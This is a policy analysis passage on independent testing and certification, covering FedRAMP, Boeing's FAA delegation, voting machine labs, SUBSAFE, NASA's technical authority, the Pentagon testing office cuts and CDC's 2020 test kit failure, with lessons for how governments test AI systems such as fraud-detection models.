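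FedRAMP's reviewers never got diagrams they considered detailed enough. Microsoft blamed the lack of a standard for such diagrams and said it had supplied comprehensive documentation in other forms. In October 2023, after 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions, FedRAMP ended the process. A new team tried again in 2024 and reviewed two of the product's many services. It reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture".

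FedRAMP authorized the product anyway, on 26 December 2024. Agencies could use it during the review, and other agencies had treated the Justice Department's approval as a sign that it met federal standards. The reviewers noted that a refusal would affect everyone already using it. FedRAMP attached a report describing the gaps and advised agencies to read the file carefully.

None of this proves that GCC High is insecure, but its number of users had become a reason to approve it, which is not evidence of security. Suppose moving one agency off the fraud model costs $2 million. Rejecting the model then costs $2 million if one agency uses it and $20 million if ten do, even if the evidence against it is the same. A government that lets agencies share an early approval should therefore limit how many can rely on it before the central review ends, and set a date when the approval expires. Similarly,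 under FedRAMP's 2026 rules, agencies should not rely on its new entry-level certification for more than 12 months unless the provider is seeking a higher one.

The layers of review were also less independent than they looked. Microsoft chose and paid the assessors. According to a former FedRAMP reviewer, two assessment firms privately told FedRAMP that they could not get the information they needed, although their official reports recommended the product. One of them, Kratos, says it would never approve a product it could not fully vet. At a meeting in December 2023, a Microsoft official argued that FedRAMP should accept the findings of the assessor and the Justice Department. Both findings may have relied on the same incomplete evidence, in which case an agency would have been wrong to treat them as two independent favourable reviews.

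### The redesign of 2025 and 2026

FedRAMP began a faster process, called 20x, in March 2025. Companies show their security through measured indicators, many of which software can check, instead of long written descriptions. GSA estimated that an authorization now took about five weeks, according to Nextgov's *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year* (2025). In fiscal 2025, FedRAMP completed 131 authorizations through the old process and 13 through 20x.

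The June 2026 rules replaced three security levels with four classes, A to D. Perplexity, an AI search company, became the first to earn a full Class C certification under 20x, which roughly matches the old "moderate" level. In November FedRAMP listed 557 certified services, 37 of them under 20x, and Will reported that nearly 100 more products had begun the new process. The old route closes to new applicants on 11 June 2027, and FedRAMP plans to end existing authorizations under it by the end of 2028, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change*.

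It is harder to tell whether agencies are sharing approvals more often. They reused authorizations 350 times in fiscal 2025, but in July 2026 FedRAMP (2026) stopped publishing reuse figures. FedRAMP says services with pilot 20x certifications are in wide use, but that it lacks the data to show this. So outsiders can count FedRAMP's completed reviews but not how many times agencies have used them.

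The redesign also changed what a certification means. In a 2024 memorandum, the White House told FedRAMP to be an expert programme that could validate companies' security claims. GSA now says that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies enough information to decide. That division is right in principle because the agency bears the risk, but many agencies may not be able to do their part. *GAO Offers Recommendations to Strengthen Federal Cloud Security Practices* (Edwards, 2026) reports that GAO told the State Department, Veterans Affairs and the Small Business Administration to fully implement their own monitoring of cloud services and their incident response plans.

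FedRAMP now lets providers change a service without advance approval if they notify their customers. This allows urgent security fixes to go out quickly, but a vendor who installs a new version of the fraud model may suddenly change its error rates. Sharing an approval is dangerous if the centre cannot reach everyone who relies on it. FedRAMP had to write rules about email after its messages on a 2025 emergency directive failed to reach providers. It blamed badly maintained inboxes and now tests whether companies answer (FedRAMP, 2026).

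### A catalogue of military models

*A marketplace for mission-ready AI* (Long, Patel and Kandasamy 2025), an Atlantic Council memo, proposes a similar arrangement for the Pentagon. The department would give vendors access to a large store of images, sonar recordings and other data. Vendors would train models on this data at their own expense and submit them for vetting. The department would score each model on common measures and check its security, relevance and ethics. Models that passed would go into a catalogue open to any unit, and vendors would earn money only when units used their models.

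The Chief Digital and AI Office would run this as a "franchise", setting the rules for entry and testing while the military services and commands ran their own operations. Units would score the models they used and send the results to the vendor and a central test team. This feedback is the plan's best feature, because a unit in the Arctic could learn how a model had performed for other units in the cold before relying on it.

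But the plan makes local testing optional. Units "could perform additional testing", and the memo does not specify who would approve a model for a particular mission. A catalogue makes this omission riskier because the top-ranked model's test score tends to overstate its accuracy. Suppose 20 vendors submit equally good models, each of which labels 80% of images correctly, and the department tests each on its own random sample of 400 images. By luck alone, the best of the 20 will score nearly 84% on average, but a unit that picks it should expect 80%.

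Paying vendors by use rewards quality only crudely. A vendor whose model counts lorries all day would earn far more than one whose model recognises a rare missile, although the second model might save more lives. Because the vendors would train on the same data, their models could also all miss whatever it lacks, so the department would need an independent test set, which the memo does not mention. Two of the writers work on military AI for the government. The third, Jags Kandasamy, runs a company that sells such AI and helps to fund the Atlantic Council commission whose principles the memo follows. This may explain why the memo lists many benefits and no risks, but it is no reason to dismiss the idea.

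### Manufacturers who test for the regulator

Aircraft certification goes further than FedRAMP, because the manufacturer's own employees make official findings. Federal law allows the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to delegate this work to qualified private individuals. At a large manufacturer, the FAA authorises a unit of engineers, employed and paid by the company, to check on the FAA's behalf that parts of a design meet the safety rules. The FAA decides which findings to delegate and supervises the unit.

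Delegation makes sense because the people who design an aircraft understand it better than a visiting inspector, and delegating routine findings lets the FAA's specialists concentrate on what is new. The safety record was also excellent, with no passenger killed in an accident on a US airline between February 2009 and April 2018.

Then two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which changed how it handled in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. On both flights a single sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

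The Transportation Department's inspector general traced the FAA's part in this in a June 2020 report. The FAA at first delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and eventually 79 of 91. Boeing had presented MCAS as a limited system for unusual conditions at high speed. It later extended the software to lower speeds and let it move the aircraft's horizontal tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, instead of 0.6. The inspector general found that Boeing did not send the FAA certification documents detailing this change. Key FAA engineers told him they had not known about it, so the FAA had used an outdated description to judge how closely to supervise MCAS.

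That September, the House transportation committee reported that a Boeing test pilot in a 2012 simulator session had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and had judged the result catastrophic. The safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about the session. A fraud model's vendor could make the same kind of mistake if it assumed that caseworkers would catch wrong flags and didn't disclose a trial in which they had missed them.

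Delegation was only part of the problem. The FAA itself decided how much training MAX pilots needed, and got it wrong. In a January 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for that decision. The group then left MCAS out of its report on training. Taking work back from a manufacturer does not help much if the regulator still depends on the manufacturer for the facts.

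Investigators disagreed about delegation itself. An international panel of aviation authorities reported signs of undue pressure on Boeing engineers acting for the FAA. A committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary concluded in January 2020 that the certification system, including delegation, was effective. Both may be right, because a system that handles thousands of routine findings well can still fail on the most important one.

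### What Congress changed and what Boeing got back

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 kept delegation but restricted it. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of any system that moves the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve the people who join a manufacturer's unit, and managers may not interfere with their official work. The FAA must also review the safety assumptions behind critical new features, including those about how pilots will react, before it delegates the finding.

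The Act also set up an expert panel, which reported in February 2024. The panel found that Boeing had reorganised its unit, which gave managers fewer opportunities to retaliate against the unit's members. However, Boeing could still punish them through their salaries and the rankings it used to decide whom to lay off.

Each aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate confirming that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly. The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue these certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In May 2025 it granted a three-year renewal of Boeing's general authorisation to act on its behalf, and from 29 September 2025 it let Boeing issue certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft again. Boeing and the FAA issue these certificates in alternate weeks.

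Alternating weeks is a good way to restore trust because it lets the FAA compare Boeing's inspections with its own. Suppose each side inspects 40 aircraft, and the FAA's inspectors find serious defects in eight while Boeing's find them in one. If both inspect equally well, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. The comparison would be more reliable if the FAA chose its aircraft at random and without notice, since managers who know when the FAA will inspect can take more care that week. An AI testing authority that lets a vendor test its own updates could similarly repeat the vendor's test on randomly chosen updates.

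### Voting machines

States and their local election offices, which deploy voting machines, make more of the decisions themselves. A 2002 law created the federal Election Assistance Commission, which adopts voluntary standards for accuracy, security and accessibility. NIST assesses private laboratories, and the commission accredits them. A manufacturer picks an accredited laboratory and pays it to test a voting system, and the commission uses the laboratory's report to decide whether to certify the system.

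Each state then chooses how much of this to require. Some states require federal certification, others require only testing by an accredited laboratory or testing to the federal standards, and some rely on their own rules. Most also do their own testing. Before an election, local officials typically run a batch of marked ballots through the machines and compare the totals with the known result. This is a good local test because it is inexpensive and checks the actual machines with the actual ballot, which federal testing does not cover.

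The laboratories have been the weak point. In 2006 the commission refused interim accreditation to Ciber, a company that had tested most of the country's electronic voting systems, because Ciber could not document that it was carrying out all the required tests. The public found out in January 2007, after the midterm elections, although an earlier warning would have helped states that had relied on Ciber's reports. An authority that doubts a laboratory should immediately tell everyone who relies on that laboratory's results.

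Later in 2007, California asked university researchers to examine three manufacturers' voting systems that had already been through federal testing and received state approval. The researchers found ways to defeat the security of all three. California withdrew its approval and restored it with conditions, such as tighter limits on how counties could use the machines. Manufacturers objected that the researchers had source code and unlimited access, without the guards and seals of a real election. That is a fair objection to any claim about how likely an attack was, but the weaknesses were real, and the earlier tests had not led anyone to fix them.

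Voluntary standards let a state such as California demand more than the federal minimum, but they also let a state demand less. They can also be slow to take effect. The commission adopted its current standards in February 2021 and did not certify the first system under them until 2025. AI vendors replace their models several times in that period, so a test standard for AI would need to separate the stable rules, such as how to count a wrong flag, from the test cases, which the authority can renew every few months.

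### Who chooses and pays the tester

A defect of both FedRAMP and the voting machine programme is that the company being examined hires the examiner. *Earned Trust through AI System Assurance* (2024), a report from NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, cites commenters who raised the same worry about AI auditors. An assessor may lose a client by failing its product, but will probably face no consequences for passing a bad one.

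The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes to break this link for audits of AI developers. Congress would create a federal clearinghouse that accredits auditors against minimum standards. AI companies that opted in would pay fees to support the auditors, and the clearinghouse, as a neutral intermediary, would assign an auditor to each audit. The memo recommends private auditors under federal oversight partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies.

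There is good evidence that assignment matters. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from assignment alone. Judging an AI model is also more complicated than measuring smoke, and gives an auditor more room to be lenient without lying.

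The clearinghouse's main weakness is that joining is optional. A developer who expects to do badly in an audit can stay out unless customers insist on one. Government agencies are large customers and could refuse to buy a high-consequence system without an assigned audit. They would still need tests of how they use the system. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". This would happen, for example, if an agency responded to claimants' complaints by pointing to an auditor's certificate.

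### When an agency can rely on somebody else's test

An agency should meet five conditions before it relies on a test that somebody else ran. The table applies them to the fraud model.

| Condition | What the agency should obtain | What to do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the evidence | The score for each test claim, all known failures, the number of attempts, and a chance to question the testers | Treat the pass as the vendor's claim and repeat the test |
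| Matching configuration and use | The version, threshold and types of claim in the test, to compare with its own | Rely only on results that the differences cannot affect |
| No pay tied to the result | Proof that the tester earns the same for a fail as for a pass, and that the vendor did not choose the tester | Have an independent tester repeat a sample |
| Spot checks | The authority's record of how often its repeat tests disagreed with the tester | Ask the authority to start checks, and rely on the tester only for minor uses |
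| A named official | A signed statement of the remaining risk, with an expiry date | Do not deploy the model |

Access matters most, because the agency needs it to check the others. When a vendor has a legitimate reason to withhold details, such as an unfixed weakness, the agency can send someone to read the material at the vendor's office. If the vendor refuses that too, the agency should record what it could not see and treat it as a risk. The Justice Department might have benefited from doing this with GCC High.

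The number of spot checks the authority needs depends on the error rate it wants to detect. If a laboratory gets 5% of its results wrong, the authority has to repeat 59 randomly chosen tests for a 95% chance of finding at least one error. Random checks are unlikely to find a single grave mistake among thousands of sound findings, such as the one over MCAS. The authority should therefore also repeat every test of a new feature that could do serious harm, and ask for the test again whenever the vendor changes that feature.

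The named official must be able to refuse approval. Ten agencies that share a test need ten such officials, because each agency has its own claimants and caseworkers. But each official accepts only the risk to their own agency. If the shared test has a 5% chance of having missed a serious defect, nobody has accepted a 5% chance that all ten agencies will wrongly stop people's payments in the same month. A government that lets agencies share a test should name one more official, at the centre, to accept that combined risk or limit how many agencies may use the model.

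## Keeping the tester independent and adequately staffed

The official who accepts the combined risk for ten agencies needs a central tester that will report bad news in time. Suppose the tester finds that the fraud model flags 4% of honest claims, twice the limit, a month before a minister is due to announce the expected savings. If the tester's manager also runs the fraud programme, that manager can ask the tester to soften the report. Whoever controls the tester's budget can cut it the next year, and whoever controls appointments can replace its head. The minister can keep the report secret or deploy the model despite it.

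A government can protect a tester's independence by giving it a separate reporting line, a budget outside the programme's control, a head whom the programme cannot dismiss, a right to publish, and some power to stop a system. Few testers have all five. CAISSI, for example, cannot compel anybody. Even a tester with all five can still have too few people to do the work.

### How the US Navy certifies submarines

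On 10 April 1963 the submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive off the north-eastern United States, killing all 129 people aboard. Sullivan (2003) gave Congress the Navy's account in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*. The Thresher had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints that had to withstand full sea pressure. During its last stay in a shipyard, inspectors checked 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique, on condition that this did not delay the ship. They found 14% substandard, which implies over 400 bad joints in the whole submarine.

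The Navy believes at least one joint failed and flooded the engine room. Salt water short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and ice probably blocked the pipes that should have blown water out of the ballast tanks. If the inspectors picked their 145 joints at random, the true number of bad joints was probably between 270 and 610. The inspectors had therefore found a serious problem, but the schedule limited what anyone did about it.

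Two months later the Navy created its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE. It covers only the parts that keep water out and those that bring the submarine back to the surface if water gets in. It does not cover fire, weapons or the reactor, which other programmes deal with, or the submarine's ability to carry out its mission.

Within that scope, workers record and sign for each weld, inspection and pressure test, independent reviewers check the records, and the Navy keeps them for the life of the submarine. The Navy calls these records "objective quality evidence", and Sullivan told Congress that it cannot certify a submarine without them, even if skilled people did excellent work. Auditors examine a sample of the work on each submarine before it goes to sea. They also periodically audit every organisation that does such work, including the Navy's own headquarters.

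Three separate offices share control. Programme managers look after cost and schedule and must comply with the safety rules. The technical authority sets those rules and approves any waiver. A safety and quality office audits everybody. Before sea trials, the official who certifies the submarine confirms that all of them agree and hears any dissent.

An AI tester could copy the narrow scope by certifying only, for instance, that the fraud model cannot stop a payment by itself and that its wrong flags stay under the limit. It could also copy the evidence rule by rejecting any vendor's claim that comes without the record of every test case. The full programme would be too burdensome for most AI, because a model may change within a month, whereas a submarine's hull stays much the same for decades.

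### The record before and after

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes, about one every three years. Between 1963 and Sullivan's testimony in 2003, it lost one, the Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard. The Scorpion did not have SUBSAFE certification, and the Navy had never lost a submarine that did. A later article from DVIDS, the US military's media service, reports that the Navy still had not lost a certified submarine.

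Luck is a poor explanation for the drop in losses. At the old rate, the Navy would have lost about 13 submarines in those 40 years, and the chance of losing no more than one would have been about one in 40,000. But the calculation does not show which change reduced the losses. The earlier period included two world wars. After 1963 the Navy also restricted how deep its submarines could go until it understood the Thresher accident, and newer designs replaced old boats. Crews and shipyards would probably have taken more care after the accident even without a new programme. There was no comparable fleet without SUBSAFE, and the Scorpion is not much use as a comparison because the Navy thinks SUBSAFE would not have saved it.

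The cause of the Thresher's loss is also uncertain. Since 2020 a lawsuit has forced the Navy to release more than 4,000 pages of records. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, volunteers who studied them concluded that several factors contributed and that SUBSAFE could have prevented the disaster. Witnesses at the original inquiry also testified about the speed of the reactor's cooling pumps and an earlier deep-dive procedure that Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, considered unsafe. If factors like these played a large part, sounder pipes would have removed only some of the danger.

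The strongest evidence for independent auditors comes from the 1980s, when none of the Navy's submarines sank. The Navy ordered a review of SUBSAFE in 1984 and made the safety and quality office independent in 1985. The office's audits and a parallel review by senior engineers found that past success had made people complacent and that they had begun to treat the standards as goals rather than requirements. Similarly, ten years without a scandal at a benefit agency could mean that its fraud model is good or that the agency has stopped checking it.

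### NASA's technical authority

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003, killing its seven astronauts, after foam from the fuel tank had damaged a wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) blames NASA's organisation as much as the foam. The board found that safety staff had said little and had often accepted serious risks without supporting analysis, although NASA had told the board that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem.

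One reason was money. After the Challenger shuttle exploded in 1986, a presidential commission told NASA to set up an independent safety office. NASA created one at headquarters, but it had no direct authority over safety work elsewhere in the agency. In 1990 GAO found that safety offices at NASA's field centres got most of their funds from the activities they were supposed to oversee. GAO suggested central funding, which NASA had still not introduced 13 years later. In 2002 a task force proposed giving an independent safety body one of "three keys" needed for a launch. The board did not think this was a perfect solution, but agreed that such a body should be able to stop launch preparations.

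A smaller incident shows why it matters who grants waivers. Shortly before Columbia's last launch, tests found that several of the rings attaching the booster rockets to the fuel tank were too weak to withstand 1.4 times the greatest expected load, as the rules required. After a cursory briefing, the chair of a meeting lowered the requirement to 1.25 times to keep the launch on schedule. The rings did not cause the accident, but someone under pressure to launch had been able to lower the test standard.

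The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the shuttle's technical standards and be the only body able to waive them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify launch readiness. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The power to define anomalies matters because an agency can come to treat faults as normal, as NASA did with foam strikes. An agency using AI to detect fraud can likewise lower its reported error rate by relabeling wrong flags as "borderline cases", even if the system is no more accurate.

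SUBSAFE was one of the models. In a transcript on the Department of Energy's website, Columbia investigators explain that making a programme ask somebody else for waivers creates a check, which had worked well in the Navy. NASA's administrator, Sean O'Keefe, called the recommendation one of the board's most difficult, according to SpaceNews, and chose a retired admiral, Walter Cantrell, to help carry it out. The new authority gave named engineers formal responsibility, called a warrant, for particular systems such as the orbiter or for engineering disciplines. *Management Makeover* (Government Executive, 2005) reports that the authority had independent funding by April 2005. NASA also set up an Engineering and Safety Center to do independent tests and analysis, as described in its plan for the space station (NASA, 2004), so objectors no longer had to rely on a programme's own calculations.

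NASA soon changed the design. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* describes three technical authorities, for engineering, safety and health. According to NASA training slides, the authorities are funded independently of its programmes, and engineering and safety authority runs through NASA's centre directors. A safety engineer paid by a project can support this work but cannot hold the authority. NASA considers that this arrangement carries out the board's recommendation.

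NASA's process seems weaker than what the board proposed. In NASA's *From the Administrator* (2013), Michael Griffin, who ran the agency from 2005 to 2009, explains that line managers generally make the decisions and that either side can appeal. He gives the example of shuttle flight STS-121 in 2006, when programme managers decided to launch and the institutional side appealed because of concerns about foam. The appeal reached Griffin, who allowed the launch, and the crew returned safely. He thought the process had worked well because a decision of that size deserved his attention.

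Griffin was right that someone at the top should decide such cases, and he had to hear the objection first. But the safe return does not show that the decision was sound, since shuttles had survived foam strikes many times before Columbia. An appeal also protects people only if the person who hears it is less attached to the schedule than the programme's managers are. Long after NASA had set up its technical authorities, an internal review and an advisory panel criticised how the agency made decisions about the 2024 test flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Two Top NASA Spaceflight Leaders Replaced*.

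For AI, only the technical authority should be able to waive a central test standard when a fault would affect several agencies. An agency's own official can waive its local rules. The head of government, or a minister they name, could overrule the authority, but only in writing and with the authority's objection attached.

### The cut to the Pentagon's testing office

Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after the armed services' own tests had missed serious faults in weapons. The services carry out most operational tests, while the office reviews their plans, watches the tests and reports independently to the Secretary of Defense and Congress. It also issued the Pentagon's manual on testing AI-enabled systems.

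On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered staff cuts at the office. His memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), cites an internal review that found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. The office could keep 30 civilian posts, including at most one senior executive, and 15 military staff. All contractor support had to end within seven days. Hegseth expected to save more than $300 million a year.

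Sources disagree about how large the cut was, mostly because they count different people. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) counts 94 staff before the order, 82 of them civilians. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports GAO's later figure of 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* (2025) also counts 100 to 200 contractors.

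| People counted | Before | After the order | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 126 | 30 | 76% |
| Civilians in post | 106 | 30 | 72% |
| Civilian and military staff, in early reports | 94 | 45 | 52% |
| The same staff plus contractors | About 194 to 294 | 45 | 77% to 85% |

The early count of 82 civilians may leave out people on loan from the armed services, since the memorandum ended such loans. Some reports put the new total at 46 because they counted the senior executive separately from the 30 civilians. The office later regained some posts, and by January 2026 it had 45 authorised civilian positions. The 45 in the table is a different figure that includes military staff.

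Most of the expected saving must come from contracts and test programmes, because the 96 abolished posts would each have had to cost over $3 million a year to account for all of it. The contractors included specialists from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation that also managed the department's raw test data.

### What GAO found a year later

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (30 June 2026) concludes that the reorganisation streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests. Action officers, the staff who assess individual weapons, told GAO that they had more programmes than before, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They lost access to test data for about two months when work on a support contract stopped. They also had less office space secure enough for studying classified systems.

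The office had 265 programmes on its oversight list in fiscal 2024 and 173 in fiscal 2025, according to GAO. Some left because testing had finished, some because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them, and others because the office decided it no longer needed to oversee them. The list shrank by 35%, but authorised civilian posts were down 64% even after the partial recovery, so the number of programmes per post rose from about 2.1 to 3.8. The posts include administrative staff, so each action officer has more programmes than that.

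Coverage is thinnest for weapons on the Pentagon's fast track (the middle tier of acquisition), which lets a programme skip some of the usual steps. The office received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to examine more fast-track programmes, according to Military Times (2026), but in February 2026 its list included only 15 of roughly 110. Action officers worried that the services could use the fast track to avoid tests that the law requires for other programmes. American civilian agencies can similarly avoid testing an AI system by calling it a pilot.

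GAO did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with a fault the testing office would otherwise have caught. But such faults may not show up until a war, and a smaller testing office will find fewer of them before then. Much of GAO's evidence comes from interviews with staff who had just lost most of their colleagues and had reason to stress the damage, but the figures for the list and the posts do not depend on opinion.

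The consequences for AI are harder to judge. One of the two directorates that the Pentagon abolished dealt with strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. The AI testing manual still does not cover generative models, and a smaller office will find it harder to write the missing procedures.

### Whether the office repeated the services' work

The Pentagon argued that the cut would remove duplication and show greater trust in the services, which have their own test organisations. *After DOT&E* (Jones, 2025) makes the fullest case for reform. Programme managers called the office's process a "black box" and complained that it asked for new tests late in development, when changes are expensive. Jones argues that testers should instead receive data continuously during a weapon's development. The office had also taken on tasks beyond its legal duties. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force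 Secretary, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the office added value but was burdensome, and that scaling it back "might make some sense".

The complaint about late demands is reasonable, and a tester should have to announce early what evidence it will require. The claim that the office caused much delay is less well supported. Jones himself cites a 2015 GAO study that found significant disputes in fewer than 10% of programmes between 2010 and 2014, usually with modest effects on cost and schedule. In the few serious cases, GAO thought the office's concerns were valid.

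Duplication is also less wasteful here because a service that wants a weapon has a reason to design an easy test, and its testers may share the developers' assumptions. William LaPlante, who ran Pentagon procurement under President Biden, told the magazine that the Air Force's test centre might lack the influence to get a fault fixed, whereas the press and Congress read the office's annual report. The office mostly provided a second opinion on tests others had run. Neither the memorandum nor Jones shows that the services could provide that opinion themselves, though it is reasonable to ask whether it had become too expensive.

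### Protection from the head of the department

The office had more formal independence than most AI testers will get, and it still lost three quarters of its civilian posts. Its protections shielded it mainly from programme managers and the services, and much less from the Secretary of Defense, who supervises the office but also wants weapons to reach troops quickly. Hegseth put all the office's senior executives on leave and appointed Carroll Quade, the Navy's deputy for testing, to perform the director's duties. Quade may have been well qualified, but he came from a service whose tests the office reviews.

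The loss of senior posts also mattered because deputies of that rank had dealt with the services on more equal terms and kept the office running when administrations changed. A central AI tester will have a similar difficulty if its staff are all junior to the people who buy the systems.

Congress responded in the 2026 defence authorisation act by requiring the Secretary to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties. In August 2026, members of the armed services committees complained that the Secretary was not doing so. They also wrote in their letter that all the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by the end of July (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). They asked for the analysis behind the $300 million estimate, which they said the department had never provided.

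A duty to request "enough" money is hard to enforce because the Secretary judges what is enough. A law could instead tie the tester's budget to the number of systems it has to examine. It could also give the tester's head a fixed term, so that a minister would have to explain an early dismissal. The simplest way to protect publication is to send each report to the legislature and the national auditor at the same time as the minister, because the department can't remove pages from their websites.

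### Why a small cut can cause a long delay

Tests take longer when staff leave, but the delay does not grow in proportion to the cut. The simplest mathematical model of a queue assumes that systems arrive at random, that the time each test takes also varies at random, and that the tester deals with one system at a time. If the tester can finish μ systems a month and λ arrive, the average time from arrival to result, in months, is

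1 / (μ − λ)

Suppose the central tester can finish 10 systems a month.

| Systems arriving each month | Share of the time the tester is busy | Average time per system | Average number waiting or being tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80% | Half a month | 4 |
| 9 | 90% | One month | 9 |
| 9.5 | 95% | Two months | 19 |

The test itself takes a tenth of a month on average, and the rest is waiting. A tester with no spare time cannot catch up after a busy week, so the queue persists. The value of the idle 20% in the first row is easy to underestimate. If a minister halves that spare capacity by cutting the tester from 10 systems a month to 9, the average total time doubles from half a month to a month.

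If the cut halves capacity to five systems a month and eight still arrive, the formula no longer applies, because the backlog keeps growing by three systems a month. After a year it reaches about 36, and a system that arrives then will wait about seven months. If staffing is then restored and the tester can again finish 10 systems a month, the backlog shrinks by only two a month, so clearing it takes another year and a half.

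Real waits would be shorter than in the model if tests were more uniform, and longer if a common deadline made every agency submit its systems in the same week. A tester under pressure may also shorten the tests or examine fewer systems, which makes the backlog seem to disappear. A government should therefore track the number of systems that go into use without a test as well as the waiting time.

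The same arithmetic supports a central tester. Suppose each of ten agencies has one tester who can finish one system a month, and each agency receives an average of 0.8 systems a month. A system then takes an average of five months from arrival to the end of testing. If the ten testers share a single queue, the average falls to about 1.2 months, because no tester is idle while a system waits at another agency. Each test still takes one tester a month.

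### When the only approved test fails

Relying on a single tester is efficient unless it makes a mistake that nobody else can correct. In January 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) began developing a test for COVID-19. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023) describes the laboratory that led the work as a research group of two or three scientists with an annual budget of $200,000 to $300,000. The laboratory had no procedures for manufacturing test kits. Its lead scientist asked for about 20 more people and got about 13, some of them part-time.

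The lead scientist for CDC's kits managed the project, took part in every stage and later had to find out what had gone wrong. Staff used about four different versions of the quality control procedure because their document systems were incompatible. CDC shipped the kits to public health laboratories before it had finished checking them.

Each laboratory had to verify the kit before using it on patients, and around 8 February several reported that they could not, because samples containing no virus were testing positive. The HHS Office of the General Counsel's *Summary of the Findings of the Immediate Office of the General Counsel's* (2020) concludes that one of the kit's three chemical reagents had probably been contaminated by material designed to imitate the virus. A later CDC investigation also found a possible design flaw. The local checks caught the fault, and the General Counsel's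 office found no evidence that contamination had given any patient a wrong result.

The harm came from the three-week delay, during which officials could not tell clearly where the virus was spreading. Until other laboratories could verify the kit, CDC's own laboratory was the only one in the country that could test patients' samples. Some laboratories verified the first kits, but the others had to wait for the corrected version, which CDC distributed by 28 February. To correct the kit, CDC left out the faulty reagent and had private companies make the other two.

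More staff might not have prevented the contamination, which one person could have caused by walking from one area to another. But a larger team could have had somebody other than the lead scientist check the kits, and a second approved source would have made the mistake less harmful. An AI test can fail in the same way. If the ten agencies may not use a new fraud model until the central tester approves it, and the tester discovers an error in its scoring software, all ten have to wait. The delay might matter little if the old model still works, but could be serious if the new one corrects a fault that is already stopping people's payments.

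### Ways to deal with a backlog

Testing in order of consequence is the cheapest remedy. Suppose two of the eight systems that arrive each month are high-consequence, and the tester interrupts other work to test them. If it can test 10 systems a month, the high-consequence systems take about four days on average instead of about 15, and the other six take about 19. If capacity falls to five a month, the high-consequence systems still take only about 10 days. The backlog still grows by three systems a month, but it contains only lower-consequence systems.

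Setting priorities does not increase the number of systems the tester can handle, however, so low-priority systems could wait indefinitely. Agencies would also start to exaggerate the importance of their systems. An agency that had called its fraud queue harmless to avoid testing might call it vital to get a quick result. The tester should use the same consequence class to set both a system's priority and the strictness of its test, so that an agency claiming high priority must also accept the stricter test.

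Surge laboratories take on extra tests when the central tester is overloaded. Two laboratories that could each finish testing two systems a month would turn the growing backlog into a slowly shrinking one. But the government has to approve them and agree terms in advance. When CDC asked outside manufacturers for material in January 2020, the manufacturers said other orders would keep them busy for at least two weeks. Regular work, perhaps one routine test a month, would keep the laboratories in practice and give the government second opinions. The laboratories would need the same spot checks as any other delegated tester.

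Time limits put useful pressure on a tester that is slow for no good reason, but their effect depends on what happens when time runs out. If the system receives approval automatically, somebody who wants to avoid testing can cut the tester's staff and wait. If the agency is barred from using the system, people may be stuck with a worse one. After a missed deadline, the agency should be able to take a high-consequence system to a surge laboratory at the tester's expense. For systems with minor consequences, automatic permission for a small trial would be acceptable. The limit should also apply to the tester's requests for evidence, which would answer the complaint about late demands.

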